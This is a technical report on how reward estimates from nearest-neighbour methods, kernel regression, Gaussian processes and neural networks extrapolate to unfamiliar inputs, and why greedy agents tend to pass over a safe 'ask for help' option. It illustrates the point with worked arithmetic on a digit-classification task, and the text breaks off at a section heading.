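# How Learned Reward Estimates Extrapolate to Unfamiliar Inputs, and Why They Miss the Safe Option

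## Estimating the reward of an action from past examples

In machine learning, reward estimation means predicting how well an action will turn out before anyone takes it. The reward is a number that scores the result, such as 1 if a user clicks on an advertisement and 0 if not, or a measure of how far a patient recovered. An agent, the program that makes the decision, has a record of past inputs, actions and rewards. It uses this record to estimate the reward of each action available for the present input, then acts on those estimates.

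The agent has little trouble estimating rewards on familiar inputs, which resemble the ones in the record. Novel inputs come from some other source, and nobody has observed any rewards on them, so the agent has to extrapolate by applying a rule that fits the familiar inputs. This matters most when one action is a safe option with a modest but dependable reward, such as asking a person for help or declining to answer. If extrapolation makes another action look better, the agent will pass over the safe option on the inputs it knows least about.

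The simplest setting for the problem is a one-shot decision, for which the technical name is a contextual bandit. (A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine, and the gambler's problem is which of several machines to play.) Slivkins (2009), in *Contextual Bandits with Similarity Information*, breaks each round into three steps. An input, or context, arrives; the algorithm picks an action; a reward between 0 and 1 comes back. The choice has no influence on which input arrives next, so there is nothing to plan for beyond the present reward. Write x for the input, a for the action, r(x,a) for the reward that action a earns on input x, and r̂(x,a) for the agent's estimate of it. Where chance affects the result, r(x,a) stands for the average reward. The greedy choice is then

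argmaxₐ r̂(x,a)

which means the action with the highest estimate. Nothing in this rule takes account of how reliable each estimate is.

*The k-Nearest Neighbour UCB Algorithm for Multi-Armed Bandits with Covariates* (Reeve, Mellor and Brown, 2018) gives the example of clinical trials in which the input might include a patient's MRI scan or genome sequence. A newer example is routing, the choice of which large language model should answer a given query. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) describes routing in the same form. The router predicts the score each model would get on the query, subtracts a charge for the model's cost, and sends the query to the model with the highest result. Much of the recent evidence on reward estimates comes from routing, because researchers can run every model on every query and see what each choice would have earned.

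### What the record contains

In most applications the agent sees only the reward of the action it took. A doctor who prescribes one drug does not find out how the same patient would have done on another. Researchers call this bandit feedback, or partial information. With full information, the data include the reward of every action for every input. Labelled images are a common source of full information, since a label such as "seven" determines the reward of every possible answer.

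Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, describe a commercial router that learns from both full and partial information. Before release, its developers ran ten language models on 5,000 prompts and scored all 50,000 answers. Once in service, the router sends each query to one model and learns at most how well that model did. Versions that learned from partial information alone scored between 69.8 and 70.7 on a 100-point benchmark scale, about the same as sending every query to a single inexpensive model (70.3). Versions with full information scored 73.5 and 74.1, but the developers had fitted them to the benchmark's own prompts, so the gap probably overstates the value of full information. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) compares the two more fairly by simulating both kinds of feedback on the same two benchmarks. Full information again did better,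 with lower regret (the reward an agent loses by not always taking the best action) throughout.

Full information requires a lot of labelling. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed 2.8 million correctness labels to cover about 300,000 queries and nine models. According to *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026), the labelling often has to start again when the pool of models or the mix of queries changes.

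### Neighbours and fitted functions

The most direct way to estimate a reward is to look up the most similar case in the record. Let d(x,x′) be a distance between two inputs, small when they are alike. Sort the stored inputs by their distance from the new input x and call them x₍₁₎, x₍₂₎ and so on, nearest first. With full information, the 1-nearest-neighbour estimate is

r̂(x,a) = r(x₍₁₎,a)

and the k-nearest-neighbour estimate is the average over the k closest:

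r̂(x,a) = (1/k) · [r(x₍₁₎,a) + … + r(x₍ₖ₎,a)]

Suppose k is 3, and the rewards at the three nearest inputs were 1, 1 and 0 for action A and 0, 1 and 0 for action B. The estimates are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, so the greedy choice is A.

Under bandit feedback, the average can include only the neighbours on which the agent took the action in question. If it took A on the nearest input and B on the other two, the estimates become 1 for A and 1/2 for B. An action C that it took on none of the three gets 0/0, which Reeve and colleagues treat as 0 by convention. If 0 is the worst possible reward, this convention ranks C last only because the agent did not try it on these neighbours.

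Their own algorithm avoids the harm. It takes every action once at the start, picks the number of neighbours separately for each action, and adds to each estimate the bonus

√(θ log t / N) + φ(t) · ρ

where N is the number of neighbours on which the agent took the action, ρ is the distance to the farthest neighbour, t is the current round, θ is a constant and φ is a function that never decreases. The bonus grows as the relevant neighbours get fewer and farther away, so it draws the agent towards actions it knows little about. That is sensible as long as rewards keep coming in and the agent can correct itself. An agent that must act on a novel input with no feedback afterwards has no such opportunity, and for it the bonus would push in the wrong direction.

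Function approximation does away with the lookup. The designer picks a family of functions r̂(x,a) with adjustable parameters, for example a neural network, and a training procedure searches for the parameters that make the squared error on the record small:

(1/n) · Σᵢ Σₐ [r̂(xᵢ,a) − r(xᵢ,a)]²

Here i runs over the n stored inputs and a over the actions. With partial information, the inner sum includes only the action the agent took. Bao and colleagues use a very simple family of functions, a weighted sum of 424 numbers that describe the query, with separate weights for each language model and a penalty on large weights. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) fit neural networks instead in *Learning to Be Cautious*, a study of how agents behave in unfamiliar situations. After training, the agent no longer needs the record, and the function returns an estimate for any input, whether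 or not it resembles the stored ones.

### The similarity premise

Both methods rest on the premise that similar inputs have similar rewards. Pasteris, Hicks and Mavroudis (2023), in *Nearest Neighbour with Bandit Feedback*, describe it as an inductive bias, which is a preference that the designer builds in before seeing any data. The mathematical version is a Lipschitz condition. For some constant L, for every action a and every pair of inputs x and x′,

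|r(x,a) − r(x′,a)| ≤ L · d(x,x′)

The constant L limits how fast rewards can change with distance. An error bound follows in one step. Leaving chance aside, the 1-nearest-neighbour estimate equals r(x₍₁₎,a), so

|r̂(x,a) − r(x,a)| = |r(x₍₁₎,a) − r(x,a)| ≤ L · d(x,x₍₁₎)

For k neighbours the same bound holds with the distance to the farthest of them.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, L is 2, and the nearest stored input is at distance 0.05, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. The greedy choice is certain to be right if the top estimate leads the next by more than 0.2, since the two could be off by 0.1 in opposite directions. At a distance of 0.2, the possible error is 0.4. At 0.5 it reaches 1, which makes the bound useless because any guess between 0 and 1 is within 1 of the truth. Slivkins builds this limit into the definitions. After rescaling so that L is 1, no distance exceeds 1, and a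 distance of 1 everywhere represents having no similarity information.

The estimate does not show whether an input is within that limit, because the formula returns a number whether the nearest neighbour is at distance 0.05 or 5. The bound also uses the same L for every action. An action that gives the same reward on every input would satisfy the condition with L = 0, so a single past reward would predict its reward perfectly at any distance. The agent cannot infer this from the general condition and has to learn from the record that this action's reward does not vary.

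Fitting a function can require a stronger assumption than that similar cases have similar rewards. Slivkins remarks that assuming linear rewards is much stronger, because it allows strong inferences about actions far from any the algorithm has tried. The same applies to inputs. A straight line fitted to familiar rewards keeps rising or falling beyond the data, so it can give estimates well outside the range of recorded rewards, while an average of past rewards always stays within that range.

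Li tested the premise by taking pairs of queries and checking whether the language models that did well on one also did well on the other. Agreement fell as the distance between queries grew, with correlations of −0.815 on a set of science questions and −0.875 on a set of school mathematics problems. Those figures come from pairs grouped by distance, which smooths out much of the variation between individual pairs. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods and found that k-nearest-neighbour estimates came at or near the top on all five benchmarks. This is weaker support for the premise than it seems, because even the best methods stayed roughly 10 to 30 percentage points below a chooser that always picks the right model. The researchers' explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are good on average. The shortfall was 5 to 12 times as large on queries that few models could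 answer as on the rest.

The bound also depends on d, which depends on how the designer represents the input. Photographs of a street before and after a snowfall are far apart if d compares pixels but close together if it compares the layout of the road. For text, the usual representation is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the words. When Bao and colleagues gave their router paraphrases of the same prompts, it switched to a different model in 16.7% of cases. They attribute this to small shifts in the embedding combined with narrow margins between the top models. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces*, a 2013 paper on such problems, notes that the numerical similarity information these methods require may be hard to obtain. In most applications nobody knows L, so the bound is more useful for understanding why estimates fail than for calculating their error.

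### Chance and ignorance

Far from the data, several reward functions fit the record equally well. Suppose an action paid 0.8 on every stored input, that those inputs lie between 0 and 1 on some scale, and that the new input lies at 5. A function that equals 0.8 everywhere fits perfectly. So does one that stays at 0.8 up to 2, falls steadily to 0 at 4 and remains there. Both have zero squared error, and both satisfy the Lipschitz condition with L = 0.4. More examples between 0 and 1 would not help, since both functions predict those correctly too. Mohammedalamen and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem with extrapolation, and they point out that it remains even when the designer restricts the class of models. The prediction at 5 therefore depends on something other than the data, such as the distance measure, the form of the network or its starting weights. (Training several networks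 from different starting points, an ensemble, is one way of bringing the disagreement into the open.)

An agent in this position is uncertain because it lacks knowledge, which differs from being uncertain about a chance event. Someone about to roll a die they know is fair can't predict which face will come up, and further study won't help. This is aleatoric uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, they are also uncertain about the probabilities themselves. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a few hundred rolls would remove most of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard account, in which epistemic uncertainty is the part that additional information can reduce. They concede that the distinction may be irrelevant to an agent that has to decide immediately. It matters when the agent can refuse or delay the decision, and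 choosing a safe option often means doing one or the other.

More training data does not always reduce an agent's uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two kinds of input, 0 and 1. All the training examples are of kind 0, and their labels are fair coin flips. The label of kind 1 equals a hidden bit that has no effect on kind 0. A million examples of kind 0 leave the agent as uncertain about kind 1 as it was at the start, while one example of kind 1 removes that uncertainty. In a noisy version of the case, if one training example in a thousand is of kind 1, the agent needs on the order of a thousand examples before its uncertainty falls much. Novel inputs can be like kind 1, and then more examples of familiar inputs don't make the agent less uncertain about them.

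Some researchers doubt that two categories are enough. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the split is too simple for the many quantities people use it to describe, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. The split is still useful here. In the digit-recognition task of Mohammedalamen and colleagues, the image and the action completely determine the reward, so a method that guards only against chance variation in the reward offers no protection.

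### How a safe option loses out

An agent may pass over a safe option because its reward is small. Suppose asking for help always gives a reward of 0.3, and the agent has learned this perfectly. If it overestimates the reward of even one other action and puts it above 0.3, a greedy agent won't ask for help. Improving the estimate for asking for help wouldn't change this, because that estimate is already right. The agent would have to consider how unreliable its estimates for the other actions are.

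In other systems, the safe option loses because the training data never labelled it the best action. Many systems learn from labels that name the best action for each input but omit the rewards. Li describes a nearest-neighbour router of this type, which counts how often each model did best on similar past queries. An option that came second on every familiar input gets a count of zero, however dependable it was. Recording the rewards would have preserved the evidence of its dependability.

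Under bandit feedback, the agent may also have seldom tried the safe option. Its estimate for that option then rests on a few rewards or, if there are none, on a default such as zero in place of 0/0. Greedy choice tends to make this permanent, because the agent stops choosing an action that looks poor early on and so gets no new rewards to correct the estimate. One of the partial-information routers that Bao and colleagues tested ended up sending 72.8% of queries to a single model and using only about two of the ten, even though its training included some random exploration. Deliberately trying the neglected action would correct this kind of estimate, but it would not help when the agent already knows that the option's reward is small.

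## Nearest-neighbour estimates and the overlooked safe action

Mohammedalamen and colleagues designed a task that makes it easy to see whether an agent takes the safe option. The agent receives an image of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of them stand for the digits 0 to 9, and each gives a reward of 1 if it matches the image and 0 if it doesn't. The eleventh represents asking for help and gives 0.25 whatever the image shows. The actions are identified only by number, so the agent has to learn from the rewards that this one is different.

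The familiar inputs are the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The novel inputs are 10,000 pictures of clothing and 20,800 handwritten letters from two other collections. The agent receives no rewards on these novel images and does no further learning. The researchers don't define the right reward for them, so they judge the agent by which actions it picks. They regard action eleven as the natural choice for a picture of a boot, because it has given some reward on every image so far, while each of the other actions has usually given none.

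Arithmetic supports that judgement. The ten digits are about equally common, so any one digit action earns an average reward of about 0.1 over the familiar images. It is worth more than 0.25 only if its chance of being right is above one in four. An agent that can read digits will easily exceed that chance on a clear picture of a 7, but it has no good reason to think that any digit action would on a picture of a boot.

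Mohammedalamen and colleagues argue that an agent that extrapolates is unlikely to choose action eleven. Although the boot looks very different from everything in the record, a nearest-neighbour agent would still copy its estimates from the closest digit, and it would pass over action eleven if even one of the ten digit actions had an estimate above 0.25. The researchers tested neural networks on the task and found a similar outcome, but they did not test a nearest-neighbour agent. The calculations below are therefore this report's own, based on the rules of the task and, where stated, on simplifying assumptions about the neighbours.

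### Counting the neighbours' votes

Suppose the agent has full information, so each stored image comes with the rewards for all eleven actions. The correct digit has a reward of 1, the other nine digits have 0, and action eleven, asking for help, has 0.25. A 1-nearest-neighbour estimate copies the rewards of the nearest stored image. If the image nearest to the boot is a 7, the greedy choice is therefore "seven". Any other stored image would also lead the agent to choose a digit, because each has a digit action with a reward of 1. With a single neighbour, the agent never asks for help, whatever the input, and neither a larger record nor a better distance measure would change that.

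With k neighbours, the estimate for each digit action is that digit's share of the k votes. Action eleven has the highest estimate only if every digit's share is below 0.25. This can't happen with four neighbours or fewer, because a single vote is then at least a quarter of the total. With five neighbours, it happens only if all five show different digits.

At the other extreme, k could be 60,000, the entire record. Each digit then gets about a tenth of the votes on every input, so the agent always picks action eleven. Even for a perfectly clear 7, it takes a reward of 0.25 when it could have had 1. It asks for help on boots only because its choice doesn't depend on the image.

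The picture changes if the agent learned from bandit feedback. Suppose it tried its actions at random during training. Each action then has its own list of images on which the agent took it, and its own nearest neighbour on that list. About one in ten of the images on the list for "seven" really are sevens, and the same goes for the other digits. If each of the ten neighbours shows a reward of 1 with an independent chance of 0.1, the chance that at least one of them does is

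1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The agent therefore overlooks action eleven about 65% of the time and picks it the other 35%.

Averaging over a few more neighbours makes the agent even less likely to pick action eleven. With three neighbours per action, a single 1 among the three gives an estimate of 1/3, which is still above 0.25, and there are now thirty neighbours that could be a 1. The agent picks action eleven only when all thirty are 0, which has a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

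The table gives the chance that the agent picks action eleven for several values of k. It assumes that the neighbours of a novel image are drawn at random, with each digit equally likely.

| Number of neighbours (k) | Same neighbours for every action | Separate neighbours for each action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 4% |
| 5 | 30% | 43% |
| 9 | 52% | 58% |
| 11 | 28% | 39% |
| 50 | 99% | 99% |

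The percentages go up and down because votes come in whole numbers. A digit needs three votes to exceed 0.25 whether k is 9 or 11, but it is more likely to get them from eleven neighbours than from nine. At k = 50 it needs thirteen votes, which is rare because chance alone would give it five on average.

These figures probably make the method look better than it is at large k, because the neighbours of a real boot are not a random draw from the record. Stored images close to the same boot are likely to resemble one another, and images that resemble one another tend to show the same digit. Thirteen matching votes out of fifty may therefore be quite common, though only an experiment could show how common.

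The size of the safe reward also matters. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated their experiments with the reward for asking for help, action eleven, set to 0.1 and to 0.5. At 0.1, a k-nearest-neighbour agent with full information would never prefer to ask for help, for any k. The ten digit shares add up to 1, so the largest is at least 0.1, and action eleven can at best tie with it. At 0.5, the agent would ask whenever every digit had less than half the votes, which requires at least three neighbours. The argument that one promising estimate is enough therefore always holds for a single neighbour with full information. For larger k, it depends on how much the neighbours disagree and on the size of the safe reward.

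### The optimizer's curse

The same problem arises for any method whose estimates contain errors. Suppose each digit action is really worth 0.1 on a novel image, and the agent's estimate of it is 0.1 plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The agent knows that action eleven pays exactly 0.25. The chance that the largest of the ten digit estimates exceeds 0.25 is

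1 − Φ(0.15/σ)¹⁰

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This comes to about 1% when σ is 0.05, 50% when σ is 0.1 and 92% when σ is 0.2. At σ = 0.1, a particular digit action has only a 7% chance of looking better than action eleven. It is the presence of ten such actions that raises the overall chance to 50%.

Each of these estimates is correct on average, but choosing the highest introduces a bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. An estimate can be high because the project is good or because the error happened to be upward, and choosing the highest favours both. On average, the chosen project will therefore turn out worse than its estimate.

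Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V₁ and μ₁ be the estimate and the true value of the option with the highest estimate, and V₂ and μ₂ those of the option that is truly best. Then

V₁ − μ₁ ≥ V₁ − μ₂ ≥ V₂ − μ₂

The first step holds because no true value exceeds μ₂, and the second because no estimate exceeds V₁. The errors don't affect which option is truly best, and that option's estimate is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the disappointment with the chosen option, must therefore average zero or more.

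Smith and Winkler also calculated that, for options of equal true value, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. In the digit task, the highest of the ten digit estimates therefore averages 0.1 + 1.54σ, which passes 0.25 once σ reaches about 0.1. The estimate for action eleven has no error, so it can't be too high by luck. An agent that chooses a digit because its estimate is higher gets less on average than it estimated, and also gives up a certain 0.25 for an action worth 0.1.

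An agent can suffer badly from this on novel inputs while showing little sign of it on familiar ones. Smith and Winkler considered three options with equally spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the estimates, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. When the spacing is three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time. (The original article printed 0.22 and 0.00 for the expected disappointments. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, attributed this to an error in their simulation model.) On a clear picture of a 7, one digit action is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0, so moderate errors won't change which action has the highest estimate. On a picture of a boot, no digit action is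 worth more than the others. Smith and Winkler describe equal true values as in a sense the worst possible case, because the options would be indistinguishable even with perfect estimates.

Their discussion of correlated errors also explains a pattern in the table. If two estimates tend to be too high or too low together, picking the higher one does less harm, because the agent has fewer separate chances of a lucky error. Errors that go in opposite directions make the curse worse, since a low estimate for one option tends to come with a high estimate for another. This happens when all actions share the same neighbours. A neighbour that votes for "seven" is not voting for any other digit, so the ten estimates can't all be low. The chance of overlooking action eleven is 65% with one neighbour per action and 100% with one shared neighbour.

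Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and combine it with a prior, a judgement of what the option was likely to be worth before the analysis. If both the prior and the errors are normal, the adjusted estimate is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (V − m)

where V is the original estimate, m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The noisier the estimate, the closer the adjustment pulls it to m. Suppose m and τ are both 0.1 and the agent's estimate for "seven" is 0.4. If σ is 0.2, the adjusted estimate is 0.16 and the agent asks for help. If σ is 0.02, the adjusted estimate is about 0.39 and it answers "seven".

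Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probability distributions. In the digit task, 0.1 is an easy choice for the prior mean, since it is the average reward for a digit action so far. The size of the error is much harder to choose, because the familiar images show only the errors on digits, which are small. An agent that assumed equally small errors on clothing would barely adjust its estimates and would keep answering "seven".

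### Weights that fall with distance

A plain average gives the fiftieth neighbour as much say as the first. A common refinement gives closer neighbours more weight:

r̂(x,a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · r(xᵢ,a), with wᵢ = K(d(x,xᵢ)) / Σⱼ K(d(x,xⱼ))

Here K, the kernel, is a function that decreases with distance. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. This method is called Nadaraya–Watson regression. K is often the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2h²), where h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance d.

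With a Gaussian kernel, such an average weights the neighbours less evenly as the input moves away from the data. Suppose h is 1, the nearest stored image is at distance 1 and the next is at 1.5. The second image then has 54% of the weight of the first. If the input moves away so that the distances become 10 and 10.5, the second image has only 0.6% of the weight of the first, although the distances still differ by 0.5. This happens because the kernel depends on the square of the distance, and the difference between the squares has grown from 1.25 to 10.25. Far enough from the data, the nearest image has practically all the weight, and the method turns into 1-nearest-neighbour. In the digit task with full information, it will therefore never choose action eleven on an image that is novel enough.

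Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, noticed this behaviour while designing an agent to play video games. To avoid putting all the weight on one data point when every neighbour is far away, they used a kernel of the form 1/(d² + δ), with δ = 0.001. With two neighbours at distances of 10 and 10.5, the farther neighbour gets 91% of the weight of the nearer one. As the distances grow, the weights even out, and the estimate approaches a plain average over the 50 neighbours the agent consults. They chose this kernel for robustness, and it also made the agent less sensitive to its settings. In the digit task, the same change could decide whether the agent asks for help. If each action has its own randomly drawn neighbours, the chance of picking action eleven far from the data would be about 35% with the Gaussian kernel and 99% with theirs.

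Gaussian-process regression also uses a kernel, but it behaves quite differently. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The designer specifies a prior by choosing a mean, often zero, and a kernel κ(x,x′), which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. The stored rewards then narrow down which functions are plausible. For a prior mean of zero, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the resulting estimate and its variance as

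estimate = κₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = κ(x,x) − κₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ κₓ

In these formulas, y is the list of stored rewards for the action, K is now the table of kernel values between pairs of stored inputs, κₓ is the list of kernel values between the new input and each stored one, σ² is the variance of the noise in the rewards, and I is the identity matrix.

Far from the data, every entry of κₓ is close to zero. The estimate therefore returns to the prior mean, and the variance rises to κ(x,x), its value before any data. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) states this for the common kernels that depend only on the distance between two inputs. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) illustrates it with fifteen points drawn from a sloping wave. The fit is good between the points, but far outside them the prediction returns to zero even though the true curve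 keeps rising.

The contrast with Nadaraya–Watson is easiest to see with one stored image. Suppose its reward for some action was 1, there is no noise, and the Gaussian-process kernel is exp(−d²/2). At distance 1, the Gaussian-process estimate is 0.61 with a variance of 0.63. At distance 3, it is 0.01 with a variance of almost 1. The Nadaraya–Watson estimate is 1 at every distance, because it divides the weighted reward by the sum of the weights, and with only one image the weight cancels.

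When estimates return to a prior mean of zero for every action, the agent no longer expects a reward of 1 for calling a boot a seven, but it still has no reason to prefer the safe option. All eleven estimates go to zero, including the one for action eleven, which gave a reward of 0.25 on all 60,000 images.

The comparison is no better while the input is still moving away from the stored images. If the actions share one kernel and one noise level, each action's estimate is a weighted sum of its stored rewards, with the same weights for all eleven. Let s be the sum of these weights. Every stored image has exactly one digit action with a reward of 1, so the ten digit estimates add up to s, while the estimate for action eleven is s/4. If s is positive, action eleven has the highest estimate only if every digit's estimate is below s/4. This is the same rule as voting among k neighbours, except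 that the estimates shrink with distance.

The variance doesn't break the tie either. Its formula uses the positions of the stored images but not their rewards, so the variance is the same for an action that always gave a reward of 0.25 and for one that gave 1 on some images and 0 on others. If a cautious designer subtracted a penalty proportional to each estimate's uncertainty, all eleven estimates would fall by the same amount and stay in the same order. The high variance helps show that the image is unfamiliar, but it doesn't help in choosing an action.

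A better prior mean would help. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* points out that robust extrapolation requires either a non-zero mean or a kernel with a longer range. In the digit task, the designer could set each action's prior mean to its average reward in the record. Far from the data, the estimates would then return to about 0.1 for each digit action and 0.25 for action eleven, so the agent would ask for help. With k = 60,000, the agent asked for help on every image, but here it could still read digits. This fix works only if the safe option has a higher reward than the average for the other actions. If the reward for asking for help were 0.05, the agent would go back to guessing the most common digit.

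### Agents that act on neighbour averages

Several game-playing agents have used neighbour averages to choose their moves. The method, episodic control, was inspired by the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in remembering particular events. The agent in *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) keeps a table with an entry for each combination of situation and action it has tried. Each entry records the highest return the agent has obtained from that action in that situation. A return is the total reward from that point to the end of the episode, and it is used because a move affects later rewards too.

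When the agent meets a situation that is not in the table, it finds the k most similar situations for each action and averages their entries. It takes the action with the highest average, except for one random move in every 200. Each action has its own store of past situations, as in the right-hand column of the table above. The researchers used k = 11 for five Atari games and k = 50 for Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes. *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same procedure and notes that the agent fills in only the missing values. The agent may therefore compare a remembered result for one action with neighbour averages for all the others. If the remembered action is a safe one, its value is fixed, while the averages for the others may be too high by chance.

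Blundell and colleagues report that, early in training on the games, the method learned from less experience than any alternative they tested, although some neural-network agents later overtook it. Part of its success on Atari came from repetition, since the agent found exact matches for between 10% and 60% of its situations, depending on the game. Labyrinth is a better test of neighbour averages, because fewer than 0.1% of situations there had an exact match, and the agent still learned quickly. But the new situations came from the game the agent was already playing, and it kept receiving rewards. Neither condition holds when an agent trained only on digits is shown a boot.

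In some experiments, the researchers measured similarity with a neural network trained on a million frames from an agent playing at random. On the game Frostbite, this version did noticeably worse than one that compared random combinations of pixels. The researchers suggest that the random player never got far into the game, so the network had a poor set of frames to learn from. If they are right, the network was itself extrapolating when it measured similarity between situations later in the game.

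Keeping only the highest return can also make the agent overlook a safe action. Suppose one action pays 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while another always pays 0.25. If the agent tries the risky action ten times in the same situation, there is a 65% chance that it pays 1 at least once. Its stored return then stays at 1, so the agent always prefers it to the safe action. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that their rule would produce strongly risk-seeking behaviour where outcomes depend on chance. However, their games were nearly deterministic, and storing the latest return instead did worse in preliminary tests.

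The agent of Pritzel and colleagues removes this fault. Its entries are running estimates that can fall as well as rise, and it learns its measure of similarity from the rewards. Across 57 Atari games, its median score after 10 million frames was 54.6% of the way from random play to human performance, compared with 45.4% for the earlier agent. In a new situation, though, it chooses an action in much the same way as the earlier agent. It looks up 50 neighbours for each action, takes the weighted average of their values and picks the action with the highest average.

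### Using the distance

To find the nearest neighbour, the agent has to calculate how far away it is, and that distance would show that the boot is unfamiliar. The estimate discards the distance, but the agent could still use it. *Continuous Episodic Control* (2022) describes an agent of the same family that ignores any neighbour beyond a set distance. An agent for the digit task could go further and ask for help whenever its nearest neighbour is too far away.

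The reply is a good one for this task, but the distance has the same limitation as the Gaussian-process variance. It shows that the image is unusual but not what to do about it, so somebody has to decide that action eleven is the right response. Mohammedalamen and colleagues accept that building in this knowledge would be easy and effective here, but they object that what counts as safe differs from task to task and gets harder to specify in advance as tasks get more complicated.

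The agent could perhaps work out the safe action from its record. Action eleven is the only one whose worst reward was above zero, so the agent would find it without a designer's help if it took the action with the best worst reward whenever an image was unfamiliar. That rule would fail if the value of asking for help varied between inputs. Mohammedalamen and colleagues built such a version of the task, in which help is available on only some images and asking for it on the others reduces the agent's reward.

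A distance cutoff can also fail when an image the agent knows nothing about is close to one it knows well. An "o" looks like a 0 and an "l" looks like a 1, so the nearest digit may be within the cutoff. The agent would then copy a reward of 1, although nobody has told it the reward for a letter.

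## What a single neural network predicts on unfamiliar images

A neural network puts the boot's pixels through the same calculation as a digit's, rather than looking up stored images, and returns eleven reward estimates. Two groups of researchers have trained networks to predict rewards in tasks with a safe option and then tested them on unfamiliar images. Their results seem to conflict. In one experiment the agents almost never chose the safe option, while in the other they chose it more often as the images became stranger.

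### Two experiments

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks on the digit task. The networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training images. Each had two convolutional layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in the image, and three more layers that combine the results. Training minimised the squared error over 100 passes through the digits.

An agent that chose the action with the highest reward estimate from one of these networks asked for help (action eleven) on fewer than 2% of the clothing images. The researchers' comparisons with more cautious agents imply an average rate of about 1% on letters. The agents treated many letters as digits. They chose "zero" for practically every o, and about nine times in ten they chose "one" for an i and "two" for a z. For an a, they mostly chose "two", "four" or "nine".

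*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar task with photographs. The agent receives 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The paper uses four collections of images. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and its unfamiliar images are corrupted copies. For OfficeHome, the training images are product pictures, and the test images are photographs, clip art and artworks of the same kinds of object. The other two come from the BREEDS benchmark, whose test images show new subclasses of familiar classes.

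The experiment compared three agents. The first used a network to predict the reward of every action, including abstaining, and took the action with the highest estimate. The second used a standard classifier, which learns to predict the best action. The third, an "oracle", used the reward rules and labelled examples of the novel images to choose the best confidence threshold for abstaining. An agent that is right with probability p expects a reward of p − 4(1 − p) from answering, which exceeds 0 only if p is above 0.8, so the oracle abstained whenever its confidence fell below 80%.

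As the images became stranger, the reward network and the oracle abstained more, while the classifier almost never abstained. All three agents earned similar rewards on familiar images. On unfamiliar ones, the reward network outperformed the classifier by a growing margin, which was large compared with its shortfall against the oracle. Kang and colleagues argue that two networks that do equally well on familiar images can behave very differently on unfamiliar ones, depending on what they learned to predict. They don't present the reward network as the best available method for deciding when to abstain.

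### Ten estimates with a fixed average

The reward networks in the two experiments had a lot in common. Both groups fitted rewards by squared error, both agents took the highest estimate, and in both tasks the safe option gave the same reward on every image. A constant reward is easy to learn. In the digit networks, the last step of the calculation is

r̂(x,a) = wₐ · φ(x) + bₐ

where φ(x) is a list of 15 numbers, called features, that the earlier layers compute from the image. The weights wₐ set how much each feature counts towards action a, and the bias bₐ is a constant that the network adds whatever the image. For asking for help, weights of zero and a bias of 0.25 fit the record perfectly.

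In a 2021 version of their paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues argue that training will reach this solution if it favours small weights even slightly, and that every network will then estimate about 0.25 for help on any image. They did not add a penalty on large weights (weight decay) to their own training, but the same conclusion follows without one if the 15 features vary independently across the digits, because any nonzero weights would then make the estimate vary and increase the squared error.

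The same algebra restricts the ten digit estimates. The ten digit rewards add up to 1 on every familiar image, and least-squares estimates add up in the same way as the rewards they are fitted to. Once training has settled, the ten estimates therefore add up to 1 on every image, including boots, so their average is always 0.1. The agent asks for help only if all ten are below 0.25, which is 0.15 above that average. In the ten-class version of the abstain task, the class rewards add up to 1 − 9 × 4 = −35, so the class estimates average −3.5, and the agent abstains if they are all below 0.

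These results are approximate because training stops before it fully converges. They can also fail if some feature is zero on every digit but nonzero on a boot. Without weight decay, training never changes the weights on such a feature, so its effect on the estimates depends on the random starting values of those weights.

The estimate for the safe option is therefore unlikely to be the problem. The important factor is how far apart the estimates for the risky actions are on an unfamiliar image, and two bodies of theory make opposite predictions about this.

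### Straight lines far from the data

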